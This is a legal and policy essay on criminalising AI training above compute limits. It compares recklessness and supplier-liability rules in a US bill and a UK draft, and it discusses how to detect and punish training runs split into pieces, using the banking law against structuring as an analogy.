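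The order would have little effect on a training crime. It covers regulations that carry criminal penalties, so it would not apply to an offense that Congress defined in full. If Congress let a department set the compute limit, the order could apply to that rule, but it exempts regulations related to national security, and the government might well put an AI limit in that category. Even if the order applied, a defendant could not rely on it in court, because it creates no enforceable rights.

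It may still influence whom prosecutors charge. When deciding whether to prosecute a regulatory offense, the Department of Justice considers the risk of harm, the possible gain, whether the person had specialized knowledge or a license in the industry, and whether she knew her conduct was unlawful. These criteria make a frontier laboratory a much more likely target than a graduate student. But a student who is guilty under the statute would still depend on the prosecutor's restraint.

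### Recklessness in the UK draft

Under ControlAI's May draft, a person can commit the offense of developing superintelligence with "reckless disregard" for the risk. Section 8 defines that phrase more broadly than its wording suggests, so it isn't limited to people who see a danger and ignore it. The person's activities must have carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping others to develop it. The person must also have gone ahead despite the risk, or "failed to give due consideration" to it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

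A developer who never thought about the risk can therefore be guilty and face up to life in prison. English law gave up a similar test for criminal damage in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic bin. They expected the fire to go out on the concrete, but it spread and caused about £1 million of damage. Under the old test, the jury had to ask whether the risk would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed the convictions and held that a person is reckless only if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable, given what he knows, to take it. Lord Bingham wrote that "stupidity or lack of imagination" should not expose anyone to conviction for a serious crime.

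Section 8 is fairer than the test the House of Lords rejected, because it compares the accused with someone who has the same knowledge. The two boys would probably not have been convicted under it. But the comparison holds AI researchers to a higher standard, since an expert should notice more. The draft's definition of recklessness includes a form of negligence.

Parliament can define the word as it likes, and English law sometimes imposes long sentences for negligence. Gross negligence manslaughter carries up to life in prison. In *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of an anesthetist who had failed for several minutes to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. But that offense requires a death and a failure that the jury finds bad enough to be criminal, while Section 8 requires neither.

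The presumption of substantial risk after a material improvement in a precursor skill makes the offense easier to prove. So does a rule that a developer's breach of the official precautions, if materially connected with the risk, is enough to establish the careless or defiant attitude unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Suppose Dahl is training a coding model in London. The regulations would have to require developers to filter their training data and to manage abilities that carry over into a precursor skill, as programming does into hacking. A bug in Larkfield's filter lets through thousands of hacking tutorials, and the model becomes much better at breaking into networks. The prosecution could prove the improvement and the faulty filter, and Dahl would then have to point to evidence that she was not reckless. If convicted, she could face a life sentence. Without the improvement,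 the faulty filter would be punishable only by a fine, and it would not be an offense if she had a reasonable excuse.

The court would also have to consider whether the risk was foreseeable, whether Dahl ignored warnings or test results, and whether she took extra precautions. Precautions count only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence rather than contain it, so keeping the model on a sealed network would not help her on this point.

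An American court would probably reject some of this. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a trial judge told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the murder conviction because jurors might have thought that they had to presume intent or that the defendant had to disprove it.

ControlAI could replace section 8 with the test from *R v G*, and few people who deserve conviction would escape it. People at frontier laboratories constantly discuss the dangers of AI, often in writing, and a developer who ignored bad test results would still be guilty. The phrase "failed to give due consideration" would better suit the offense that carries only a fine.

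### Recklessness in the US bill

The Sanders bill also punishes reckless violations, as Schlangen notes in Reason. In American criminal law, recklessness normally requires awareness of the risk, as the Supreme Court noted in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), so unless the statute says otherwise, this standard would be harder to meet than the one in the UK draft. How much it protects the accused depends on what they must be reckless about.

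This standard works well for the pause on training above 10^25 operations. Larkfield's chief executive would be guilty, having seen a real chance of exceeding the limit and chosen not to ask for the figures. An engineer who made an honest arithmetic mistake would not be guilty.

A recklessness standard gives frontier developers much less protection under the ban on listed abilities. Nearly all of them expect their next model to be better at hacking and at AI research. OpenAI, for example, plainly knew about the risk when it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model. The jury would then have to decide only whether the risk was unjustifiable. A prosecutor would argue that risking the creation of a banned system is never justified, which would make the offense close to strict liability for frontier laboratories. The defense would point to new medicines and competition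 with China. Jurors would in effect be deciding whether anyone should build frontier AI, a question Congress was supposed to answer by passing the law.

Congress could reserve the 20-year maximum for people who know that a system has a banned ability and continue anyway, and set a lower maximum for recklessness. The *Model Penal Code* grades homicide similarly, generally treating a reckless killing as manslaughter and an intentional one as murder.

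### Executives and employees

Hundreds of people may work on a large training run, and each may know about only part of it. American law makes a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, at least partly for its benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and let the jury add together what different employees knew. If Larkfield's pre-training team knew about its 9 × 10^24 operations and the fine-tuning team knew about the other 10^24, a jury could find that the company knew the total even if no single employee did. Some later courts have been skeptical of this approach.

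Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, senior managers in the US can be guilty of a violation they didn't know about. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned the head of a small company that repackaged drugs and had shipped some that were mislabeled or too weak. The jury convicted him but not the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four, holding that food and drug law covered anyone with "a responsible share" in the shipment, even if he was unaware of any wrongdoing.

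In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied this to the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250. Inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, notified him by letter, and found rodents again at a later inspection. He said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Court held that his failure to use his authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation was enough to convict him, though an executive who was powerless to prevent it would have a defense.

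This suits a minor offense, such as failing to set up a system to track how much computing a company's training runs use. Park's fine is a poor precedent for a 20-year sentence. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a divided appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although they said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. One of the two judges in the majority stressed that the executives had at least been negligent.

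The UK draft would extend liability much further down a company, because contributors would have to show under section 22 that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known and took precautions. In ordinary English law, someone who helps with a crime is liable only if they intended to assist or encourage it. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *R v Jogee* (2016) and held that foreseeing that someone else might commit a crime is only evidence of that intention. Many British regulatory laws also make directors and managers liable, but usually only if they consented to the offense, connived in it or, in some laws, neglected their duties.

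Section 22 can treat an assistant more harshly than the person she assists. To convict Larkfield's chief executive of intentionally developing superintelligence, the prosecution would have to prove his intent, whereas the engineer who fixed bugs in the code would have to show that she could not reasonably have known what the code was for.

British judges might soften this. In *R v Lambert* (2001), police caught a man carrying a bag with two kilograms of cocaine in it, and he said he did not know it contained drugs. The statute required him to prove this, and the maximum sentence was life. Most of the judges in the House of Lords thought the presumption of innocence required a milder reading: he only had to raise some evidence, and the prosecution then had to disprove his claim. A court would probably read the word "show" in section 22 the same way. The engineer would still have to raise evidence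 on all three points, including that she took "all reasonable steps". That might mean questioning her managers, reading plans for work outside her own team, and reporting or resigning as soon as she became suspicious.

The employees who worry most about AI would find it hardest to claim that they could not have known. Some of them want a ban, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that current employees of AI companies, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, endorsed the American bill. A rule like section 22 would give such people a strong reason to leave frontier laboratories, where they are well placed to notice and report an illegal run. A narrower rule could cover employees who intentionally help with a run while knowing the facts that make it illegal, and executives who ignore a specific warning.

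## How can the law reach a training run split into smaller pieces?

Larkfield's best defense in the opening example was that its two stages were separate runs, each below the limit. Developers can make this argument about any threshold, because pausing and resuming training lets them describe one long project as several short ones. They can also divide the work among cloud providers, so that none of them sees all of it, or among companies that look unrelated on paper. *Beyond Training* lists other methods that start from somebody else's model: fine-tuning it, reusing its components and enlarging it.

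Researchers call splitting a training run into smaller pieces "compute structuring", after the way bank customers split large cash payments to keep them out of government files. Congress has been trying to stop the banking practice since 1986, with mixed results.

### The $10,000 rule

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Some customers responded by making several smaller transactions, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to "structure" transactions for the purpose of evading the reports (31 U.S.C. 5324). Another section set the punishment for anyone who violated the rule "willfully".

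In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's check, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to go with him to nearby banks. He bought several checks, each from a different bank and each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew this was illegal, and the jury convicted him.

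In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by a 5–4 vote. He admitted that he had split the purchases to avoid the reports, but because the statute used the word "willfully", prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting them was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week because she fears a tax audit, and someone else might split deposits for fear that bank records will attract burglars. Ginsburg also cited an 1873 opinion in which the Court said that a person could lawfully avoid a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more by writing two $10 checks.

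The four dissenters answered that anyone who splits up tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates cash and can't claim to be surprised. The Treasury had considered making banks warn their customers about the structuring offense but dropped the idea. Cloud contracts could carry a similar warning at almost no cost.

Within months, Congress sided with the dissenters and deleted the word "willful" from the structuring law, as Williams explains in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it, but not that she knew structuring was a crime. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten if the defendant was also breaking another federal law or the structuring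 was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

The government later took money from real business owners like Ginsburg's hypothetical shopkeeper. Congress had also allowed civil forfeiture of structured money, in which the government sues to take the property without having to convict anyone. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. The next year it took about $107,000 from Lyndon McLellan, who owned a convenience store in North Carolina. Prosecutors charged neither with a crime, and both eventually got their money back. In 2017 a Treasury watchdog found that the money was lawful in about nine out of ten of the seizures it sampled. Investigators had pursued such cases partly because they were quick to settle.

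The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring except in exceptional circumstances, and the Justice Department adopted a similar policy in 2015. Since 2019, the Taxpayer First Act has allowed the IRS to seize structured money only if it came from a crime or the owner was hiding one, and has let the owner ask for a prompt court hearing. Structuring lawful money is still an offense.

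The banking law went wrong by punishing people for avoiding a report even when the report would have revealed nothing illegal. A training law can avoid this mistake by punishing splitting only when the pieces together exceed the limit. A small laboratory that, like the shopkeeper, keeps every model under the threshold to avoid paperwork would then be complying with the law.

### Adding up the pieces or punishing the split

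Banks also work under an aggregation rule, which has caused less trouble. When a bank knows that several cash deposits in one business day are for the same person, it must add them together and report them if the total exceeds $10,000. The customer's reasons don't matter. California's SB 53 has a similar rule for AI. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. In a criminal statute, the combined total would be the element the prosecution has to prove.

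Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and four runs use 3 × 10^23 each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^24. Suppose also that nobody has a license and everyone knows the totals. The table compares two kinds of aggregation rule with an anti-structuring offense, which punishes anyone who splits a model's training to evade the limit.

| The four runs | Aggregation by model | Aggregation by developer | Anti-structuring offense |
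|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield trains one model in four stages, and an email says the breaks are there to avoid needing a license | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Larkfield trains one model in four stages because its funding arrives every quarter | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Four companies secretly agree to take turns training one model | The fourth is guilty; the others may be accomplices | Not guilty | All four guilty |
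| Four strangers each build on weights that the previous one published | The fourth is guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Larkfield trains four unrelated models for four customers | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Larkfield trains four unrelated small models because a large one would need a license | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty, if one model must exceed the limit |

Aggregation by developer does worst here. Larkfield would be guilty of training four small models that nobody meant to ban, and the rule would not cover the secret agreement. A legislature could fix the second problem by counting allied companies as one. American securities law similarly treats investors who act together to build up a stake in a company as a single shareholder for disclosure purposes. The first problem has no such fix, because capping a company's total training is a different policy from capping the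 size of a model.

Adding up compute by model fits the purpose of a training limit much better, since a model trained in four stages is about as capable as one trained without a break. Larkfield's quarterly funding justifies the breaks but doesn't excuse it from getting a license. The fourth stranger is a harder case because she did only a quarter of the work. If she knew the earlier totals, she could have applied for a license or stopped. If she didn't, a requirement of knowledge or recklessness would protect her as much as it protects the graduate student in the earlier example.

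In the table, an anti-structuring offense adds only a direct charge against the first three companies, which prosecutors could probably reach through conspiracy anyway. The offense is more useful where the runs share no weights. Suppose a developer uses one run to train a model that writes training data and another to train its successor on that data. Under the European Commission's approach to distillation, the first run would not count toward the second model's total. A legislature that copied that exclusion could use an anti-structuring offense against developers who arrange their work this way to stay under the limit, while leaving ordinary distillation alone. Prosecutors would need evidence of purpose, such as internal messages, and would often not have it.

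The post-training cap in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would already make Larkfield's second stage illegal. But the draft's definition of a training run has no provision for adding several later runs together. A criminal statute based on it should include one.

### Who could spot a split run?

A cloud provider can fairly easily tell when one customer has spread a training run over several of its data centers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) found that detection is much harder when the customer uses several providers, because each sees only its own share. It suggested that a well-chosen threshold could force a developer to use more than ten providers, which might deter many people.

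*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes combining providers' information. Providers would verify their customers' identities, estimate the size of each job from measurements they mostly already collect, and report large jobs to a regulator. Software would add up a customer's consecutive jobs, as well as any simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. Because the pieces may be small, screening has to start well below the legal limit. For a limit of 10^26, the paper suggests screening jobs of 10^24 or more.

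They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", but they rely on assumptions and did not test the system. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that these providers will share data with each other or a regulator, though such sharing is only partial so far. Their procedure also starts from a single customer's identity, so the four companies with a secret agreement would look like four customers unless the identity checks revealed who controlled them.

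The scheme also requires providers to recognize training without reading their customers' code. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether readings such as power use, temperature and memory use are enough. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, and their software distinguished training from other work 98.2 percent of the time. On the hardest disguises, which were new to the software, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent. The largest tests used machines with eight chips, so nobody knows how well the results carry over to a cluster of thousands.

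The software also misclassified about 3 percent of other jobs as training. A provider running 10,000 non-training jobs would get about 300 false alarms, and even a correct alarm would show only that somebody was training a model, which is usually legal. The alarms are reliable enough to decide where to send an inspector, but not to convict anyone. The models' weights would provide better evidence, because an expert can often compare two sets and tell whether one model was derived from the other.

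An older proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), would have the chips themselves record that evidence by saving occasional snapshots of the weights they were training. Inspectors would then examine a sample of the chips. The paper includes a proof that a developer can't improve her odds of avoiding detection by spreading the run over more chips or over successive groups of chips. Each chip would hold fewer snapshots, but inspectors would be more likely to pick a chip that took part. Chips now in use do not keep such records, so the proof does not help police them, though it is an argument for building chips that do.

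### Training without a large data center

Most of these detection methods work best if a large run needs thousands of chips in one place. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. Newer "low-communication" methods let separate groups of chips work alone for many steps before combining their results. When developers trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024, the groups synchronized only once every 38 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concluded that such methods make it "significantly more feasible" to split a run across several clouds, but that it was unclear whether anyone would try.

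Seferis and Fist accept that their system would fail if the groups hardly needed to communicate. They thought this unlikely to matter soon, partly because the experiments they reviewed had trained models of at most a billion parameters. That reason is now much weaker, because Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, has since been trained this way using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half of MIRI's limit.

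Rahman also modeled what a determined developer could do with ordinary internet connections and sites too small to fall under any registration rule yet proposed. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The 10^25 figure is roughly three times the cost of doing the same work in one place. The first estimate is fairly reliable, because the run would be only about twice the size of one that somebody has already done. The largest run would be about 200 times the size of any published example, and Rahman says the figures become very uncertain beyond that scale. He works at MIRI, and his results point to a difficulty with MIRI's own proposal.

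The wording of MIRI's draft already covers distributed runs. Chips count as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are, and governments may not break up clusters to avoid registering them. Aggregation by model would also apply to a distributed run unchanged. It might be easier to prove that such a run exceeded the limit, because distributed training wastes many operations. In Rahman's model, a developer has to perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to get the benefit of 10^25, and a statute could count all of them.

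The difficulty is finding the run. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed as politically unacceptable and thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little. He prefers a registry of chips, inspections at short notice and rewards for whistleblowers, like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. He would also require registration of clusters with a lot of memory, even if their processing speed is under the limit. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 run by about half.

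Whistleblowers are a serious threat to a very large split run, because somebody has to install and maintain the equipment at every site. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a 10^26 run hidden in small pieces behind other businesses' electricity meters would need about 130 hosts. By Rahman's model, which allows for the wasted work, it would need thousands of sites. The purchases would also leave a financial trail, much as structured bank deposits do. A 10^24 run is much harder to catch in either of these ways, because a few people can install the $1.6 million of hardware it needs, and that hardware is a tiny share of the chip market. A country that set its limit that low would have to rely mainly on knowing where the chips are.

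## When should supplying chips or cloud computing be a crime?

Very few developers make their own chips, so an unlicensed training run usually needs a supplier. A legislature could punish a chip seller or cloud provider that serves a barred project. But a supplier provides the same chips or computing to barred and lawful projects, and often can't tell the two apart.

### What American law already punishes

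Some suppliers can already go to prison under US export-control law. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls (50 U.S.C. 4819), a person who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The section covers causing or helping with someone else's violation, acting with intent to evade the rules, and selling, financing or servicing an item while knowing of a violation. The main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (50 U.S.C. 1705), has the same maximum penalties.

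For a company, the civil penalty can be larger than that fine. The Commerce Department can impose a penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, without proving willfulness. If Coldharbour rents out 10,000 H100s for a month at $2 per chip-hour, it earns $14.4 million and could owe $28.8 million.

For years these rules hardly affected cloud computing. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that a company selling computing capacity "would not be the 'exporter'" of what its customers made with it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could therefore rent them in another country.

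The bureau began to close this gap in May 2025 with its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider may require a license if the supplier knows that the provider will train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An American who knowingly provides "any support" for such training may also need a license. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and companies may not "self-blind". However, a supplier will rarely know how someone plans to use a model before it has been trained.

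Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the license requirement no longer depends on what the model is for. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centers. That is about 760 H100s, which would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The rule treats a Chinese drug company the same way as a weapons laboratory, although Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation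 systems of online shops and social media companies.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. Congress gave the department power over exports and transfers of items, but Senator Dave McCormick's office said in December 2025 that the statute "does not explicitly address remote access". A data center that bought its chips lawfully and later rented them to a Chinese firm would need a license under the rule, but it could argue in court that it had not transferred anything.

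The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would settle the point by adding remote access to the statute. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page lists it as still before the Senate Banking Committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate acts.

The House bill defines remote access as access by a foreign person on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Read literally, that describes the customer's state of mind, although the drafters presumably meant the provider's. The bill adds that the definition does not lower the mental state required for crimes, so prosecutors would still have to prove willfulness. A narrower Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), would apply only to customers from certain countries and only to uses that have "demonstrated a serious risk". One of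 its examples is training a model that evades human control by deception. Its controls would end after ten years.

Neither version would affect an American provider renting to an American developer. Coldharbour could lawfully supply Larkfield with any number of chips, so a country with a training limit would need a separate offense for domestic supply.

### Three models for a supply offense

Suppose the government has publicly barred Larkfield from training large models. Larkfield rents 10,000 H100s from Coldharbour anyway, through a front company called Fenwick Weather.

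American terrorism law contains two offenses of "material support", a term that covers almost any property or service except medicine and religious materials. One of them, 18 U.S.C. 2339A, punishes anyone who provides such support, or disguises its source or ownership, knowing or intending that someone will use it to prepare or carry out a listed crime. A version for AI might read: *it is an offense to supply chips or computing power, knowing or intending that someone will use it for an unlicensed run.* The crime would be complete once Coldharbour supplied the chips or computing power, so Coldharbour could be guilty even if Larkfield abandoned the run at a tenth of the limit.

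The other offense, 18 U.S.C. 2339B, depends on who gets the help. It punishes anyone who knowingly supports a foreign organization on the State Department's list of terrorist groups, knowing about either the listing or the group's terrorism. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), some Americans wanted to teach a Kurdish and a Tamil group to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The Supreme Court held that the statute could forbid even this, though not independent advocacy, and that the supporters did not have to want any violence. The Court accepted that peaceful help can free up a group's other resources for violence.

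The AI version would make it an offense to supply computing power to a developer on the government's list, knowing that the developer is listed. The Court's reasoning about resources applies well to computing. Even if Coldharbour ran only real weather simulations for Larkfield, that would free Larkfield's own 2,000 chips for the forbidden run.

But the government can list only developers it has noticed. In the original example, nobody had heard of Larkfield, so this offense would not have applied. Listing would also ruin a domestic company, so the government should first have to give the company notice and a chance to respond. An American appeals court required roughly that in 2001 for foreign groups with a presence in the United States.

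Sanctions law also relies on published lists, but it deals better with front companies. The Treasury treats a company as blocked if listed people own at least half of it, even if the company itself isn't listed. The law also bans evasion and causing someone else to commit a violation. In 2017, a Singapore group, CSE Global, agreed to pay about $12 million because its dollar payments for Iranian projects had caused banks to unknowingly break US sanctions. A compute version would be: *nobody may supply large amounts of computing power to a listed developer or a company it owns, evade this ban, or cause someone else to break it.* An innocent breach could lead to a civil penalty, and a willful breach could lead to prison. If Fenwick deceived Coldharbour, Fenwick's managers would be guilty of causing the violation.

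Existing law already covers ordinary aiding and abetting. Anyone who helps with a crime, intending it to succeed, is guilty of that crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the defendant took part in a marijuana sale at which somebody fired a gun. The Supreme Court held that to convict him of aiding the gun offense, prosecutors had to prove he knew about the gun early enough to back out. The Court did not decide whether a shop owner is guilty of aiding a crime if he sells a gun to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use it.

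*Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) makes that shop owner harder to convict. Mexico had sued American gun companies, claiming they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The case was civil, but it depended on the criminal law of aiding. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. A supplier aids a crime only if it takes part in the crime and wants to bring it about, and Mexico's allegations showed only that the companies were indifferent. A cloud provider that knows some of its customers are probably breaking the training limit would therefore not be aiding them, even if it could easily do more to stop them.

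Coldharbour could be involved in one of three ways. In the first, it inspects Fenwick's papers, which are convincing forgeries. In the second, its sales manager notices that Fenwick employs no meteorologists and shares an address with Larkfield, but she asks no questions. In the third, she knows about the illegal run and sets up the Fenwick account to hide it.

| Model | Fooled by forgeries | Ignores the warning signs | Sets up the disguise |
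|---|---|---|---|
| Help for a crime (2339A) | Not guilty | Guilty only if willfully blind | Guilty |
| Help to a listed developer (2339B) | Not guilty | Guilty only if willfully blind | Guilty, whatever the chips are used for |
| Sanctions | No crime, but a possible civil penalty | Civil penalty; a crime only if willful | Guilty, also of evasion |
| Aiding and abetting | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |

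Under all the models, the manager who arranges the disguise is guilty and the one who is fooled is not, so the choice of model matters mainly for the manager who ignores the warning signs.

### Suppliers who don't ask

The Supreme Court defined willful blindness narrowly in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), where a company had copied a deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court said that a person is willfully blind only if she believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Coldharbour's manager is probably willfully blind if she tells her staff not to look up Fenwick's owners, but she isn't if she is merely busy and incurious.

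A supplier's liability also depends on what it sells. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold thousands of morphine tablets a month by mail to a small-town doctor. The Court distinguished an earlier case about people who sold sugar to bootleggers, because morphine was a restricted drug and the amounts were far beyond what an honest doctor could use. Renting AI chips within one country is still mostly unrestricted, like selling sugar. A licensing system would make the chips more like morphine, because a provider would then know that an unlicensed customer might be planning a crime.

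A legislature could avoid most arguments about willful blindness by telling providers what to ask. American regulators have already started to do this. The November rule requires "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls a data center's customers. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires the buyer to have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users, according to the Federal Register.

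For a training limit, the duty could apply to any customer renting more than, say, 500 H100s. The provider would have to identify the customer's owners and get a signed statement about whether the customer planned to train a model. If the planned run was over the limit, the provider would check the license number against a public register. Knowingly skipping these steps could be a minor crime, and carelessly skipping them a civil matter. A provider that took the steps would be protected from prosecution (a "safe harbor") unless it knew the truth anyway. The second Coldharbour would lose that protection if the manager never checked Fenwick's owners. The first would keep it, and the people behind Fenwick would be guilty of lying.

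The law must also cover a cloud provider that learns partway through a training run that the run is unauthorized. A chip seller cannot take back chips it sold in January, but Coldharbour can disconnect Fenwick in an afternoon, so continuing to provide the service after learning about the run should count as a new act of supply. The November rule already applies a similar idea to data centers that start serving restricted customers after receiving their chips.

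### Reporting suspicious customers in the UK draft

The law could also require cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the government. The US Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would make such reports voluntary, as the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). But a provider earning $14.4 million a month from one customer has a financial reason not to report that customer.

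Under ControlAI's May draft for the UK, suppliers of any size must report customers they suspect of an offense. Section 12 counts as a supplier anyone who "produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available" AI computing power in the country, which would include a university department that shares one server. English judges have set a low bar for suspicion. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money-laundering case, the Court of Appeal defined it as thinking there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the relevant facts exist. The home secretary would have to publish guidance on warning signs, which would help suppliers. The draft sets no maximum for the civil penalty for failing to report.

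But Coldharbour might also be guilty of recklessly facilitating superintelligence. If Larkfield's model became much better at hacking, the draft's presumption of substantial risk would apply to Coldharbour too, because its service would be "materially connected with" the improvement. Since the draft's version of recklessness includes carelessness, an account manager who overlooked a warning sign could in theory face life in prison, while the company paid a civil penalty for not reporting it. Only individuals, not companies, can use the section 22 defense for people who could not have known.

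Reporting does not clearly solve the problem either. The draft doesn't say whether a provider that has reported a customer may continue to serve it. If Coldharbour continues, its report proves that it had suspicions, and if it stops, it may alert Larkfield. The promised self-reporting scheme would reduce liability, but not remove it, for people who give useful information about someone else's offense before they are under investigation.

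British money-laundering law handles this better. A bank that suspects a payment can report it and ask for consent to proceed. If the authorities do not refuse within seven working days, the bank has a defense. ControlAI could copy this, preferably with a shorter deadline for answering cloud providers, because 10,000 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in a week.

### Would providers turn researchers away?

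Critics of broad supplier liability can point to banking. In 2013, Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms because it feared that criminals might misuse them. One was Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families, and which went to court to keep its account. Barclays did not need to think Dahabshiil was guilty to drop it, because the account earned too little to justify the risk.

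An academic customer would look to a cloud provider much like one planning unauthorized training. A research group that rents 64 H100s for a week pays about $21,500 and performs roughly 1.5 × 10^22 operations, about 1/650 of 10^25. If a provider's staff could go to prison for misjudging that customer, the provider might refuse it, or anyone with a foreign passport or an unfamiliar employer. Large laboratories that own data centers would not be affected, so the law could also concentrate the industry further.

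This is a strong objection to negligence or strict liability, and to a duty of suspicion that covers every server. It is much weaker against an offense that requires knowledge, because a provider can avoid committing that offense without turning anybody away. A threshold of 500 chips would exempt the research group from the checks, but it would also exempt a developer who split a large run among many small accounts, unless the provider traced them to one owner. Tracing owners is itself a burden. In 2025, the Commerce Department wrote a rule that extended its lists to companies' affiliates and removed ignorance of ownership as a safe harbor, according to Parker Poe (2026), but it suspended the rule for a year as part of trade negotiations with China. Missing some split runs seems acceptable if it keeps ordinary researchers out of the system, at least while the training limit is around 10^25.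 With a limit of 10^24, the supplier threshold would have to be lower and the objection would be harder to answer.

### Funders and staff

Money is as necessary to a large run as chips, and export-control law already prohibits financing a transaction while knowing of a violation. The law firm Hughes Hubbard notes that the bureau warned banks about this in October 2024. A training law could similarly punish a person who pays for a run knowing it is unlicensed.

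The Sanders bill would go further, since it covers funding and reckless violations. Given what its sponsors say about current models, a prosecutor could argue that anyone who now funds a leading laboratory is disregarding an obvious risk. That might include a pension fund that buys newly issued shares, but perhaps not one that buys existing shares, because the laboratory receives nothing from that sale. ControlAI's draft doesn't list funding as an offense, but a funder who contributes to an offense could be liable under the general rule on participants. The draft's jurisdiction rules let a court treat funding decisions as evidence that a person abroad directed work in the UK.

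Whether an investor should be punished depends on what it knew when it paid. Tansley Partners gave Larkfield its money in January. If Tansley learned about the illegal run only in April, it could no longer stop the project by withholding the money, and a conviction would punish it for an investment that was innocent at the time. If it had agreed to pay in quarterly installments, it could still have withheld the April payment. Making it a crime to pay after learning the facts would cover that April payment but not the January investment. It would also give funders a reason to pay in stages and ask to see the license.

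A similar line works for a supplier's employees. The manager who invents the Fenwick account should be guilty, but the technician who replaces its broken chips should be guilty only if he knows what the chips are for. Until 2007, American sanctions law specifically punished any officer, director or agent of a company who "knowingly participates" in a violation, according to OpenJurist's notes on the statute. That phrase would suit a supply offense.

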